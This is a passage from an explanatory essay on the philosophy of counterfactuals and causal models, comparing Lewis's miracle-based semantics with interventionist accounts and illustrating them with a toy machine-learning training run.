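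Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's analysis fails to produce the asymmetry in many ordinary cases. If we start with Gretta's egg frying in the pan at five past eight and run the laws backwards, the egg rises from the pan and goes back into its shell. This requires an extraordinarily precise arrangement of molecules. If we alter that arrangement slightly and run the laws backwards again, the egg just stays in the pan. The result is a world with one small miracle that matches ours perfectly from five past eight onwards, but in which Gretta never cracked the egg. Lewis's priorities give no clear reason to prefer a world that matches our past instead. An interventionist avoids this problem because the equations run from cracking to frying, but that doesn't explain why the equations run in that direction.

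### The moments before the antecedent

Perfect match favours a late miracle, but one that comes too late would produce the absurd jumps that a short run-up is meant to avoid. In *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds*, Nolan calls the problem of how much run-up to allow "tricky and unsolved". Any run-up also brings back a little backtracking, since it changes what happened just before the antecedent. Lewis accepted this, but hoped that there was no definite answer about how the immediate past would have differed. A definite and detailed dependence would have looked too much like backward causation.

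An intervention changes a variable while leaving earlier events as they were, but some counterfactuals require earlier events to differ too. Schwarz's *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* adapts a case from Bennett in which a dam bursts and sweeps cars off a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died, and nobody would have held an inquiry into how the cars had disappeared. Let E be 1 if cars enter the road shortly before the flood, R be 1 if they are on it when the flood comes, and I be 1 if there is such an inquiry. A plausible equation is I = E × (1 − R). If we set R to 0, E is still 1, so I is 1 × 1 = 1 and the inquiry takes place.

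Lewis's ranking does better here. Making several cars vanish would take a big miracle, so the closest world is probably one where a smaller, earlier miracle kept them off the road. An interventionist can get the same answer by intervening on E, but the supposition was about R. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, calls a theory strictly interventionistic if it always makes the variables in the antecedent independent of their causes. He offers a class of counterexamples to such theories.

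The same thing can happen in a training run. Changing a stored label just before training reads it usually leaves no record that conflicts with the change. But if the program has already computed a checksum, a number that will reveal any later change to the file, changing only the label would make the run stop with an error. Someone who asks what the system would have learned from a different label means a change made before the checksum was computed.

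### One early miracle or many late ones

So far both methods have concerned one change at a time, but Woodward's main example against Lewis's ranking involves several. An event C causes E directly, and also causes it through n intermediate events, C1 to Cn. Would E have occurred if none of the intermediate events had? Setting them all to 0 leaves C and its direct route in place, so E still occurs. On Lewis's theory, one candidate world keeps C and has n miracles, which break the links to the intermediate events. Another has a single earlier miracle that prevents C and everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, at least for large n, the world with one miracle is closer, so E would not have occurred.

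Woodward thinks this answer is wrong. The answer also matters for the analysis of causation, because a counterfactual theory needs suppositions like this one to distinguish direct effects from indirect ones.

We can add the case to the training run by letting the filter S set a third variable, R, which now stands for whether the forum posts reach a search index that the finished system consults. The equation for R is R = S, and because the index contributes to the behaviour, let B be 1 if w2 + 0.5 × R is greater than 0.4. Suppose both labels had been 0.

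| | Filter S | Each label | Index R | Final weight | w2 + 0.5 × R | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Each label changed separately | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Filter changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the interventionist account, we change each label separately, so the index stays as it was and the system still gives bad advice. With two labels, Lewis's ranking probably gives the same answer. Flipping two bits takes two small miracles, but it preserves a perfect match with the actual world for longer than changing the filter does, and perfect match outranks avoiding small miracles. With a million labels, as in the earlier case with a second dataset, the flips may add up to a big miracle, and then the world where the filter changes is closer. Lewis's answer about the index may therefore change somewhere between two and a million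 labels, although each label depends on the filter in the same way however many there are.

A follower of Lewis could reply that a million identical flips may not be diverse enough to count as a big miracle, since Lewis thought big miracles consist of many and varied small ones. They could also reply that a smaller miracle may be enough. If the program builds the index first and then writes all the labels with one command, a single fault in that command changes every label and leaves the index alone. Then the two accounts agree again. But whether they agree now depends on program details that the causal model leaves out, while the interventionist answer is the same however the program writes its labels. The interventionist answer is the useful one for an engineer who wants to know what the labels contribute apart from the index.

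### Whether miracles can replace interventions

In 2013, Luke Glynn proposed keeping causal models but evaluating their counterfactuals as Lewis does, with miracles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* quotes his claim that causal modelling analyses "perform just as well when combined with the Lewisian semantics". Alexander Reutlinger argued similarly that setting a variable by a miracle does everything Woodward's more demanding notion of intervention does.

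For a single change with no awkward run-up, such as Nixon's button or one label, Glynn is right. Pearl even describes his own method in these terms. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, compares replacing an equation to Lewis's "little miracle" and shows that the two can give the same probabilities. His argument uses Lewis's idea of imaging, in which each world that the supposition excludes passes its probability to the closest worlds where the supposition holds. Pearl adds that worlds with the same history up to the change count as equally close, and that they share the probability in proportion to what they had before. If z stands for that history, the result is the usual formula for an intervention:

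P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Imaging differs from ordinary updating on evidence. People who don't go to the doctor are less likely to be ill, so learning that someone stayed at home lowers the probability that she is ill. Imaging instead moves the probability of worlds where she is ill and goes to the doctor to worlds where she is ill and stays at home. The probability that she is ill stays the same, so imaging gives her no reason to avoid the doctor for the sake of her health.

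In the search index case, Glynn's claim depends on how we choose the miracles. If every variable in the supposition gets its own miracle, the index stays at 1, as it does under an intervention. But this rule uses the variables and arrows of the causal model, and it doesn't follow from Lewis's four priorities. If we use those priorities to choose the miracles, the two methods can disagree when there are many labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same reply to Glynn, that it is unclear where to put the miracles without causal information. In the valley road case, however, Lewis's priorities give a better answer than a literal intervention.

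Any physical process that changed the moon's pull, such as moving another massive body, might also affect the tides directly. It may therefore be physically impossible to intervene on the pull in a way that affects the tides only through it. Lewis's analysis avoids this difficulty because a miracle can change the pull alone. Woodward answers that we can use Newton's theory to work out what such a change would do to the tides, and that this is enough. The two accounts therefore handle this case about equally well.

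The other case involves pairs of entangled particles, whose spins are related by a conservation law. On a theory like Lewis's, the spin of one arguably counts as a cause of the spin of the other. It doesn't count as a cause if interventions must be possible in a demanding sense, because nobody can use one spin to control the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most physicists agree there is no causation here. Their view favours Woodward over Glynn, but not Pearl over Lewis, since simply setting one spin to a new value seems to give the same result as a miracle.

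### Keeping both the laws and the past

Another drawback of miracles is that, as Nolan remarks, hardly anyone would suppose that leaving a chip uneaten would have taken one. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2023), begins with two claims that sound true: if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. But if the laws are deterministic, those laws and initial conditions together imply that you chose as you did. Lewis gives up the claim about laws, while Dorr, in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, gives up the claim about initial conditions.

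Gallow uses bets to show that either choice leads causal decision theory to give bad advice. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take bet a. But causal decision theory recommends the act that would have the best expected result, which is bet b on Lewis's account of counterfactuals. If you are going to take a, you will win $10, but taking b would involve a miracle and win you $11. If you are going to take b, you will win $1, but taking a would involve a miracle and win you nothing. Similar bets on the initial conditions cause the same problem for Dorr.

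To avoid this, Gallow gives up the principle, held by Lewis and most others, that if B and C would each have been true had A been true, then so would anything that follows from B and C together. On Gallow's theory, a counterfactual is true if some correct causal model makes it true. In a correct model, every combination of values of the variables must be possible, and each equation must hold in worlds not too different from ours. One correct model contains your choice and whether there is a miracle, with no influence between them, so changing your choice doesn't produce a miracle. Another contains your choice and the initial conditions, also with no influence between them, so changing your choice doesn't change the initial conditions. But no correct model contains all three, because no possible world has the actual initial conditions, no miracle and a different choice. So no correct model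 makes it true that the laws and the past would both have been as they are if you had chosen differently.

Schwarz objects that correct partial models should combine into a larger one. Under Gallow's theory, you should accept a bet that the laws hold and another that the initial conditions are what you think they are, but the theory doesn't determine whether you should accept a single bet that combines the two.

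Schwarz also argues that Gallow's theory fails with slightly vaguer variables. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1, and we use a variable for whether laws of this general form hold, with either number, rather than whether the actual laws hold. Every combination of this variable, the initial conditions and your choice may now be possible, so all three can appear in one model. But if the general form and the initial conditions stay fixed, you can choose differently only if the number is 0, and then history may have gone differently from the start. Gallow's theory could then imply that if you had bet that some well-documented event never happened, you would have won.

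Gallow replied to several of Schwarz's objections in the comments on the post. To deal with run-ups, he suggests that variables carry presuppositions. If a switch opens a duct by moving a lever, one variable for the switch's position has a value even when the switch has come loose, while another has a value only when the switch is connected to the lever. People normally mean the variable that presupposes the connection. This may give the right answers, but it uses the choice of variables to settle some of what Lewis settled by similarity.

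Nolan allows impossible worlds, so a single world can contain the actual laws, the actual past and a different choice that they rule out. He represents a world as a set of propositions that need not include everything its members entail. He grants that this approach has drawbacks of its own.

### Changing one equation at a time

Whenever we model an intervention, we assume that we can replace one equation and leave the others unchanged, an assumption called modularity. In *Modularity*, Cartwright says that Pearl, Woodward, the philosopher Daniel Hausman and several economists take it to be a universal feature of causal systems. She argues that there can be causation without it. In a carburettor, for example, the shape of one chamber can affect several relationships between fuel and air at once. Reshaping the chamber to change one relationship changes the others too, although each is causal.

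In the training run, both updates use the same step size. Suppose the weight after the first example had been 0.25 instead of 0.5. An engineer could bring this about by overwriting the stored weight, and the second example would then raise it to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. She could also halve the step size, but that would change the second equation too, so the second example would raise the weight only to 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.44. Overwriting the weight leaves the second equation unchanged. Because programmers can overwrite almost any stored value, modularity is a much safer assumption for a training run than for a carburettor or an economy.

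Hausman and Woodward had used modularity to argue that once we know a variable's direct causes, it is statistically independent of everything except its effects. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they concede that Cartwright exposed gaps in their argument, and they restate it without accepting all of her criticisms. *A Theory of Structural Determination*, also by Gallow, raises a different worry. It argues that if equations only record counterfactuals, nothing guarantees that we can change one relationship without disturbing the rest.

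Cartwright, in *Counterfactuals in Economics*, also complains that the counterfactuals economists study rarely answer a genuine "what if" question. This problem can arise even where modularity holds, as in the search index example. A manager who asks what would have happened without the forum posts probably means "if we had set the filter differently", which would also have kept the posts out of the index. If the engineer sets only the two labels to 0, she will report that the system would still have given bad advice, even though the filter change would have prevented it.

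## The view that causal models need counterfactuals to give them meaning

In the training run with two examples, the equation y1 = S sets the first label to the value of the filter setting. Both were actually 1, but that fact alone can't make the equation correct, because y1 = 1 and S = y1 fit it too. The usual answer is that y1 = S summarises counterfactuals, namely that changing the filter setting would have changed the label, but changing the label would not have changed the filter setting. If so, a causal model helps us calculate with counterfactuals but doesn't explain why they are true.

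More data would not settle which equations are right. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, discusses these recovery rates for 700 patients, which come from a textbook by Pearl and two co-authors:

| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| High blood pressure | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All patients | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

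Patients who took the drug recovered more often overall, but less often within each blood pressure group. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, the overall figures are the right ones and the drug helps. If blood pressure instead affects who takes the drug, we should compare patients within each group and weight the groups by size. On that calculation, 78 per cent would recover if everyone took the drug and 83 per cent if nobody did, so the drug does harm. Both causal models fit the table perfectly and differ only in what they imply would have happened if everyone had taken the drug.

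### A circle between causes and interventions

An equation can't summarise every counterfactual about its variables, because backtracking ones would make effects look like causes. Woodward's answer is that it summarises counterfactuals about interventions. In his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), an intervention on X with respect to Y is a process I that meets four conditions:

- I causes X, and X no longer depends on its other causes.
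- I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also causes Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the route through X.

Every condition in Woodward's definition of an intervention uses the idea of a cause, and he defines causes by what interventions would change, so his account is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists circularity as one of two standard complaints against such theories. The other is that they tie causation too closely to what people can manipulate.

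Woodward accepts the circle but argues that it is harmless. To test whether a drug causes recovery, we need to know that the coin toss that decides who gets it doesn't affect recovery in some other way. We don't need to know whether the drug works, so a false claim about the drug can fail the test. Glynn turned to miracles to avoid the circle, but Woodward replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the circle helps to explain why interventions and miracles give different answers. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, agrees that Woodward's circular definitions are informative, because the links between them rule out many combinations of causal claims. But Hall thinks Woodward gives up too quickly on a reductive account, which would explain causation in non-causal terms.

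The reply also leads to a regress. To show that the coin toss has no other effect on recovery, we would have to intervene on the coin toss, and then show that this was a proper intervention too. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, credit Michael Baumgartner with this point. In practice, researchers stop at a claim nobody doubts, such as that coin tosses don't cure people. That is enough for finding out what causes what, but it doesn't tell us what causation is. Spohn draws a similar contrast in *Reply to Jim Woodward's Comments on Wolfgang Spohn's Laws of Belief*, where Woodward follows the order in which we come to know things, while Spohn follows the order in which we should define them and so avoids the circle.

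Michael Strevens objected that Woodward's definitions make causation depend on which variables we choose. Suppose a setting lets in forum posts that raise a weight by 0.75, and also adds a safety batch that lowers it by 0.75. In a model with only the setting and the weight, no intervention on the setting changes the weight, so the setting doesn't count as a cause. If we add a variable for the safety batch and hold it fixed, turning the setting off lowers the weight by 0.75, so the setting does count as a cause.

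Woodward replied that whatever is a cause relative to one set of variables remains a cause when we add more. We could then call something a cause, without qualification, if it is one in some model. Strevens answered that adding variables can also make something stop counting as a cause. *Interventionism Defended* takes Woodward's side. In both models in the example, the weight would have been the same with the setting off. The models differ only in whether the setting counts as a cause, which matters less to someone who wants to know what would have happened.

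### Deriving the equations from physics

Hall's own account of what makes an equation true builds on a proposal by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. We take the complete physical state of the world at the time of the antecedent, change it locally so that the antecedent is true, and work out what follows under the actual laws. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. To find out what would have happened if she hadn't, we replace the throw with Suzy standing idle, which Hall treats as the default, and the window stays whole. We need no miracles, because we don't ask how the world got into the altered state. We also compare only states of the world at one time, whereas Lewis compared entire histories.

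We find a variable's equation by repeating this for every combination of values the earlier variables could have. Halpern derives equations from an ordering of worlds in much the same way, but Hall uses the laws of physics instead.

Hall shows with a diagram of simplified neurons that leaving out a variable can make the equations wrong. A lamp with a backup battery has the same structure. The mains (C) supplies the lamp (E) through a cable (D), and the battery comes on only if the mains fails. All three variables are actually 1. Someone who omits the battery might write D = C and E = D, which wrongly imply that the lamp would have gone out if the mains had failed. Hall's method lets every earlier variable appear in an equation, and it gives E = 1 − C + C × D. If C is 0, E is 1 whatever D is, because the battery takes over. Any two models built this way agree on every counterfactual about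 a single variable that both can express.

The method requires each value of a variable to describe a definite situation. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and hers gets there first. Halpern and Pearl's model includes a variable that is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if it doesn't. Hall objects that 0 covers two situations, since Billy's rock may be nowhere near the bottle or may be flying over broken glass. Setting the variable to 0 could therefore mean removing the rock, which leaves the bottle whole, or breaking the bottle early. Hall gives the variable three values instead.

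Hall's method also assumes that we work forwards in time, and Elga's egg raises the question of why we should. Heitmann tries to answer it with the Mentaculus, a system developed by the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer. It combines the laws of physics, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, and a probability distribution over the microscopic states compatible with that beginning. Loewer uses it to analyse counterfactuals, whose consequents are often probabilities, so Heitmann replaces each equation in a causal model with a function that returns probabilities. He then reconstructs the causal graph from Loewer's counterfactuals, and argues that this explains why causes come before effects and why the graph has no loops.

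However, the account may still be circular. To find out whether X affects Y directly, Heitmann has to hold fixed the variables on causal paths from X to Y, which seems to require already knowing those paths. He grants that it is far from obvious whether one can specify the right counterfactuals without mentioning causes.

Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, argues that counterfactuals can't give equations their meaning, because counterfactuals don't guarantee modularity. He instead proposes a relation of structural determination between variables, which does guarantee modularity, and uses it to give truth conditions for counterfactuals. In this respect he is closer to Pearl, since the counterfactuals depend on the equations.

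### One ordering for laws and for what is normal

*Structural Equations and Beyond* (Huber 2014) begins from another problem with equations. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink that nobody has poisoned, and the person he is protecting survives. That person survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as Halpern's forest burns if there is lightning or a dropped match. When both conditions hold, people say that the match caused the fire, but not that the antidote caused the survival. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore added to causal models a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. Poisoning is abnormal, so a world where the antidote would have made a difference is too abnormal to count.

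Huber replaces the equations and the normality ranking with a single ranking of worlds by distance. Two rules adapted from Lewis's priorities constrain this ranking. Worlds that match the actual values of the exogenous variables are closer than worlds that don't. Among worlds with the same exogenous values, violating an equation early in the causal order makes a world more distant than violating any number of later equations that depend on it.

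The order of the rules matters. Suppose lightning is the exogenous variable and it caused a fire. A world with neither lightning nor fire breaks no equation, while a world with lightning and no fire breaks one. If keeping the equations came first, it would follow that without the fire there would have been no lightning, which is backtracking.

Huber proves that a ranking of this kind agrees with the equations on every counterfactual the causal model can express. The ranking also handles suppositions containing "or" and counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. Huber starts with a ranking by normality and updates it on the actual values of the exogenous variables. The updated ranking determines which counterfactuals are true, and Huber keeps the original for judgements like the one about the antidote.

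Huber concludes that equations are unnecessary, since we can recover them from the ranking. But he treats distance between worlds as basic, and his second rule uses the equations to constrain it. His result shows that one ordering can serve both purposes, but not what makes that ordering the right one.

### Which actions count as interventions

Testing a causal model requires deciding which actions in the world correspond to which interventions in the model. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the most natural way to decide this makes the model impossible to refute.

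In their example, Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will go on varying as before. He does something that makes B always 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well and should try again. Eventually he finds an action that makes B always 5 and leaves A varying as before, and she takes this to confirm her view. But Sofia only accepts that Omar has intervened on B alone if A still varies as before, so her prediction could not have failed, even if B caused A.

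Their general argument uses causal Bayesian networks, which give each variable a probability distribution conditional on its parents (its direct causes in the graph). They think the same points apply to structural equations. In a network, the probability of a full set of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(z_1, …, z_n) = P(z_1 | parents of Z_1) × … × P(z_n | parents of Z_n)

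An intervention replaces some of these factors. On the natural reading, an action carries out an intervention if it gives the chosen variables their new factors, leaves every other factor unchanged, and creates no dependence that the graph excludes. The distribution after such an action is the product of the same factors that the model uses for its prediction, so an action counts as the intervention only if the prediction comes true. Every network that fits the data from the undisturbed system therefore passes every test, even if its arrows point the wrong way.

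Jørgensen and colleagues then ask whether another reading could do better. They list four requirements that all sound reasonable:

- An action that produces exactly the distribution predicted for some intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predictions.
- Whether an action counts as one intervention doesn't depend on which others we are considering.
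- An action that creates a dependence excluded by the graph doesn't count as an intervention.

Their theorem is that, for any action that changes the distribution, only the circular reading meets all four. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. To count as an intervention, its result must respect the graph. So the model contains some intervention e, perhaps one that replaces every factor, for which it predicts exactly that result. Considering e alongside d can't change whether the action counts as d. The action also counts as e, because it produced the distribution predicted for e. But it can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so the predictions for d and e are the same, and the action did exactly what the model predicted for d.

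Anyone who wants a testable model must therefore give up at least one requirement. One option is to count any action that sets B to 5 as an intervention on B, even if the action seems to have changed A too. Omar's attempt that fixed A at 1 would then refute Sofia's model. But this rule also rejects sensible models whenever some available action changes two variables at once.

Another option is to count an action as an intervention on a variable only if it is the simplest way to set that variable. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the participants start exercising hard to compensate. Smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to take up smoking, so it doesn't count as an intervention on smoking. Jørgensen and colleagues compare this rule to Lewis's closest worlds, and it has a similar weakness, because people can disagree about what is simple.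 In one of their examples, a person going left can stop at three places, two with a reward and one with a penalty, and a model predicts a reward two times in three. The prediction is right if the simplest action is to choose a place at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest place, which has the penalty.

This limits Pearl's claim that mechanisms make judgements of similarity unnecessary. The claim holds for calculations within a model, but under the simplicity rule we need a similar kind of judgement to connect the model to real actions, and we can't get it from the model. Measuring distance by counting interventions, as Galles and Pearl did, would bring back the circularity.

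### Program code and coarse variables

The problem is much less serious for a training run whose variables are the ones in its code. Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception for artificial neural networks, because programmers build them as causal models and it is clear what it means to set a single neuron's value. The same reasoning applies to the update rule. Suppose an engineer sets the first label to 0, trains again and gets a final weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. She can check the code and the stored values to see whether the equation is wrong or she changed something else by accident.

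One could still argue that the code alone doesn't make the equations true, since a printed copy of the program updates no weights. The equations are true of a particular computer because it would have stored a different weight if it had read a different label. With Hall's method, we can give this counterfactual a physical basis by changing the state of one memory cell and working out what follows. So equations may get their meaning from counterfactuals even here, but this doesn't change the engineer's calculations.

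It makes more difference when the variables are coarser than the code. In a simplified model from Jørgensen and colleagues, heart disease, measured on a continuous scale, rises by 2 for each unit of LDL cholesterol and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL. A model that includes only total cholesterol fits the undisturbed data if heart disease rises by 0.5 per unit. But a treatment that adds a unit of LDL raises heart disease by 2, and one that adds a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. On the circular reading, a defender of the model can always say that neither treatment changed total cholesterol alone.

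Let H be the number of harmful examples in the training run, y1 + y2, which is actually 2. If H had been 1, the final weight would have been 0.5 or 0.25, depending on which label changed, and the bad behaviour occurs only above 0.4. By Hall's standard, H is too coarse to have an equation for the behaviour. The engineer could keep H if she specified how to change it, for instance by having the program set one of the two labels, chosen at random, to 0. The average final weight would then be 0.375, and the system would show the behaviour half the time.

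Honesty is a harder case because no line of code sets it. Developers might try to increase it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or with constitutional AI, which trains a model using a set of written principles. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that researchers have no shared understanding of whether these count as the same intervention. Suppose someone claims that more honest models give bad advice about drug doses less often, but a team trains a model to be more honest and it gives bad advice more often. If the training also made the model readier to answer medical questions, the claim's defender can reply that the team didn't change honesty alone. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance which training methods count and which other traits those methods may change.

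## Suppositions that do not name a single change

An engineer might say of a training run, "If the first or the second label had been 0, the system wouldn't behave like this." An intervention sets a variable to a stated value, but this supposition covers three settings of the labels. The final weight is 0.5 if only the first label is 0, 0.25 if only the second is, and 0 if both are. With a threshold of 0.4, only the first of these settings preserves the behaviour. A standard causal model has no equation for "one or the other", so the engineer's claim has no truth value in it.

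On Lewis's analysis it has one, because he allows any supposition that holds in some accessible world. His priorities favour a world that matches ours for as long as possible. Training reads the second label after the first, so a miracle that changes only the second label can come later. So in the closest world only the second label is 0, and the engineer's claim is true. This seems an odd reason for it to be true. Schwarz, in *Unspecific antecedents*, notes a similar problem with "if I had gone for a run today, I would feel less tired". The speaker means a run at one of the usual times, but Lewis's priorities favour a late one.

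A supposition can also be vague without containing "or", as in "suppose the second example had not been there". If the engineer deletes the example, training stops after the first one with a weight of 0.5, and the behaviour occurs. If she keeps it and changes its label to 0, the weight is 0.25 and the behaviour doesn't occur. If the program replaces it with another example labelled 1, the weight is 0.75, as before. For the first example, deleting and relabelling both give 0.5, because the weight starts at 0 and an update towards 0 leaves it there. An engineer who tried both methods only on the first example might wrongly conclude that the choice never matters.

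The original equations can't represent a deletion, so we have to add a variable K, which is 1 if training uses the second example and 0 if it doesn't, and write w2 = w1 + 0.5 × K × (y2 − w1).

### Trying every way of making it true

Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist Counterfactuals*, extends causal models to suppositions containing "or", "and" and "not". The extension borrows Kit Fine's idea that a sentence can have several truthmakers, each of which is wholly relevant to its truth. Here the truthmakers correspond to interventions:

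- "X is x" has one, which sets X to x.
- "X is not x" has one for each other value of X.
- "A and B" has every consistent combination of a truthmaker of A with a truthmaker of B.
- "A or B" has all the truthmakers of A, of B, and of "A and B".

A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds after every intervention that makes its antecedent true. By this rule, the engineer's claim is false, because the behaviour remains when only the first label is 0. "The system would still behave like this" is also false. Her claim would be true if the threshold were 0.6, because none of the three weights is above 0.5.

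These rules guarantee that "if A or B, C" implies both "if A, C" and "if B, C", a principle called simplification of disjunctive antecedents. Lewis's analysis doesn't guarantee it. On a hot day, the closest worlds where it rains or snows may all be worlds where it rains. In that case, "if it had rained or snowed, the match would have been cancelled" doesn't imply that the match would have been cancelled if it had snowed, though most people would take it to.

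Simplification conflicts with the rule that logically equivalent antecedents can be substituted for each other. If the first label had been 0, the system would still have shown the behaviour. "The first label is 0" is logically equivalent to "the first label is 0 and the second is 1, or both are 0". If we substitute the second antecedent for the first, simplification implies that the system would have shown the behaviour if both labels had been 0, which is false. Briggs therefore gives up the substitution rule, so counterfactuals with the same consequent can differ in truth value even when their antecedents are true in exactly the same worlds.

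### When the antecedent is already true

Briggs's logic also rejects modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer C from "if A, C" and A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* retells the example. A captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner, the soldier shoots, and the prisoner dies. It seems true that if the soldier had shot, then even if the captain hadn't given the order, the prisoner would have died. The soldier did shoot, but it doesn't follow that if the captain hadn't given the order, the prisoner would have died, because a loyal soldier would not have fired.

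In the causal model, the problem arises when we intervene on a variable that already has the supposed value. Setting the shot to 1 changes no fact, but it replaces the equation Shot = Order with Shot = 1, so removing the order no longer prevents the shot. The same happens in the training run, where the second label was already 1. If we set it to 1 and then turn the filter off, only the first label changes, the final weight is 0.5 and the behaviour occurs. If we only turn the filter off, both labels change and the final weight is 0. Modus ponens fails only when the consequent is itself a conditional.

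Lewis's followers can't easily accept this. In his framework, modus ponens holds as long as no world is closer to ours than our own, which is hard to deny. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* (Stern 2021) keeps this principle about closeness and changes how nested conditionals work, adapting a proposal by Vann McGee. To evaluate "if A, then if B, C", we add A to a list of hypotheses, then add B, and ask whether C holds in the nearest worlds where everything on the list is true. If B contradicts A, we drop A. In the nearest world where the soldier shoots without an order, the prisoner dies, so the nested sentence is true. Modus ponens still fails, but now because of the rule for nested conditionals rather than because of which worlds are near.

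Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, keeps modus ponens by allowing interventions only on exogenous variables, which leaves the equations unchanged. To evaluate "if A were true, C would be true", we find the smallest sets of changes to the exogenous variables that make A true, and check whether C holds after each. Any antecedent built with "and", "or" and "not" picks out a set of exogenous values, so complex antecedents are no harder to handle than simple ones. If A is already true, we change nothing, so the nested sentence about the soldier is false on this account.

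Vandenburgh needs an extra exogenous variable, such as a fault that can flip one label, to suppose that only that label was different. Without that variable, the only way to change a label is to change the filter.

Stern's answer fits the soldier case better, since most readers accept the nested sentence. The choice matters little for the training run, because an engineer can say "if the filter had been off and the second label had still been 1", and both theories then give a weight of 0.5, provided Vandenburgh's model includes the fault.

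### Giving "or" a probability

Pearl considers whether imaging could fill the gap, since moving probability to the closest worlds where the supposition holds needs no equation for "or". Suppose an action X has three options, x1, x2 and x3, and z stands for everything that the action can't affect. Imaging on "x2 or x3" gives:

P(y) after imaging = Σ_z P(z) × [P(y | x2, z) P(x2 | z) + P(y | x3, z) P(x3 | z)] / [P(x2 | z) + P(x3 | z)]

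This describes an agent who observes z and then chooses between x2 and x3 in the usual proportions for that z. Pearl objects that perhaps nobody had that agent in mind.

In his example, a taxi driver takes some visitors to a terrible restaurant, and they wish they had asked for either of the other two in town. Drivers take 80 per cent of visitors to the first restaurant and 10 per cent to each of the others. If we know only this, imaging gives each of the other two a 50 per cent chance. Now suppose that one driver in ten always goes to the third restaurant, while the rest go to the first restaurant eight times in nine and to the second otherwise. The overall figures are the same. But if the visitors rule out the first restaurant, nine drivers in ten will go to the second, so its chance is 90 per cent instead of 50.

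Causal models leave suppositions containing "or" undefined, and Pearl concludes that this is "a wise warning". He imagines a defender of imaging objecting that the models do this even when they specify every mechanism. He answers that a full specification would include how drivers react when they lose an option. Without that, we can say only that the probability of a good meal lies between its values at the second and third restaurants.

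Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, calculate a single probability for such a counterfactual by averaging the results of Briggs's interventions, giving more weight to those that disturb the model less. In their example, two soldiers probably fire at a prisoner if the captain signals, and the prisoner has died. Given his death and the probabilities Rosella and Sprenger assume, he would have had a 0.598 chance of surviving if one particular soldier hadn't fired, and a 0.9 chance if neither had.

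To measure disturbance, they count how many of the model's counterfactual dependences an intervention breaks. Stopping one soldier breaks one, and stopping both breaks three. Weights proportional to 1, 1 and 1/3 become 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, so if at least one soldier hadn't fired, the chance of survival would have been:

3/7 × 0.598 + 3/7 × 0.598 + 1/7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.64

Imaging gives 0.56 or 0.57, depending on which worlds count as closest. Rosella and Sprenger object that this is lower than the result of any of the three interventions. It would mean that the prisoner's chances are worse if at least one soldier holds fire than if one particular soldier does.

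Their own weights depend on how much detail the modeller includes. Suppose she adds a variable for a radio that carries the signal to the first soldier. Stopping that soldier now breaks three dependences: the captain's influence on him, the radio's influence on him, and the radio's influence on the prisoner. Stopping the second soldier still breaks one. The first soldier's refusal therefore gets a third of the weight of the second's, although the soldiers behave as before. The number of arrows in a diagram is not a good enough reason for the weights in such an average.

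### Two switches and one light

Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2017), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, tested how people understand such sentences. They described a hallway light with a switch at each end. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down, and off otherwise. Both are currently up. Each participant in an online survey judged one of five counterfactuals as true, false or indeterminate. Each also judged a control sentence, "if switch A and switch B were both down, the light would be off", which is false. Of 2,299 native speakers of American English, the researchers kept the 1,425 who passed their checks. Most of the others got the control sentence wrong.

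| Counterfactual | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A was down, the light would be off | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| If B was down, the light would be off | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If A or B was down, the light would be off | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
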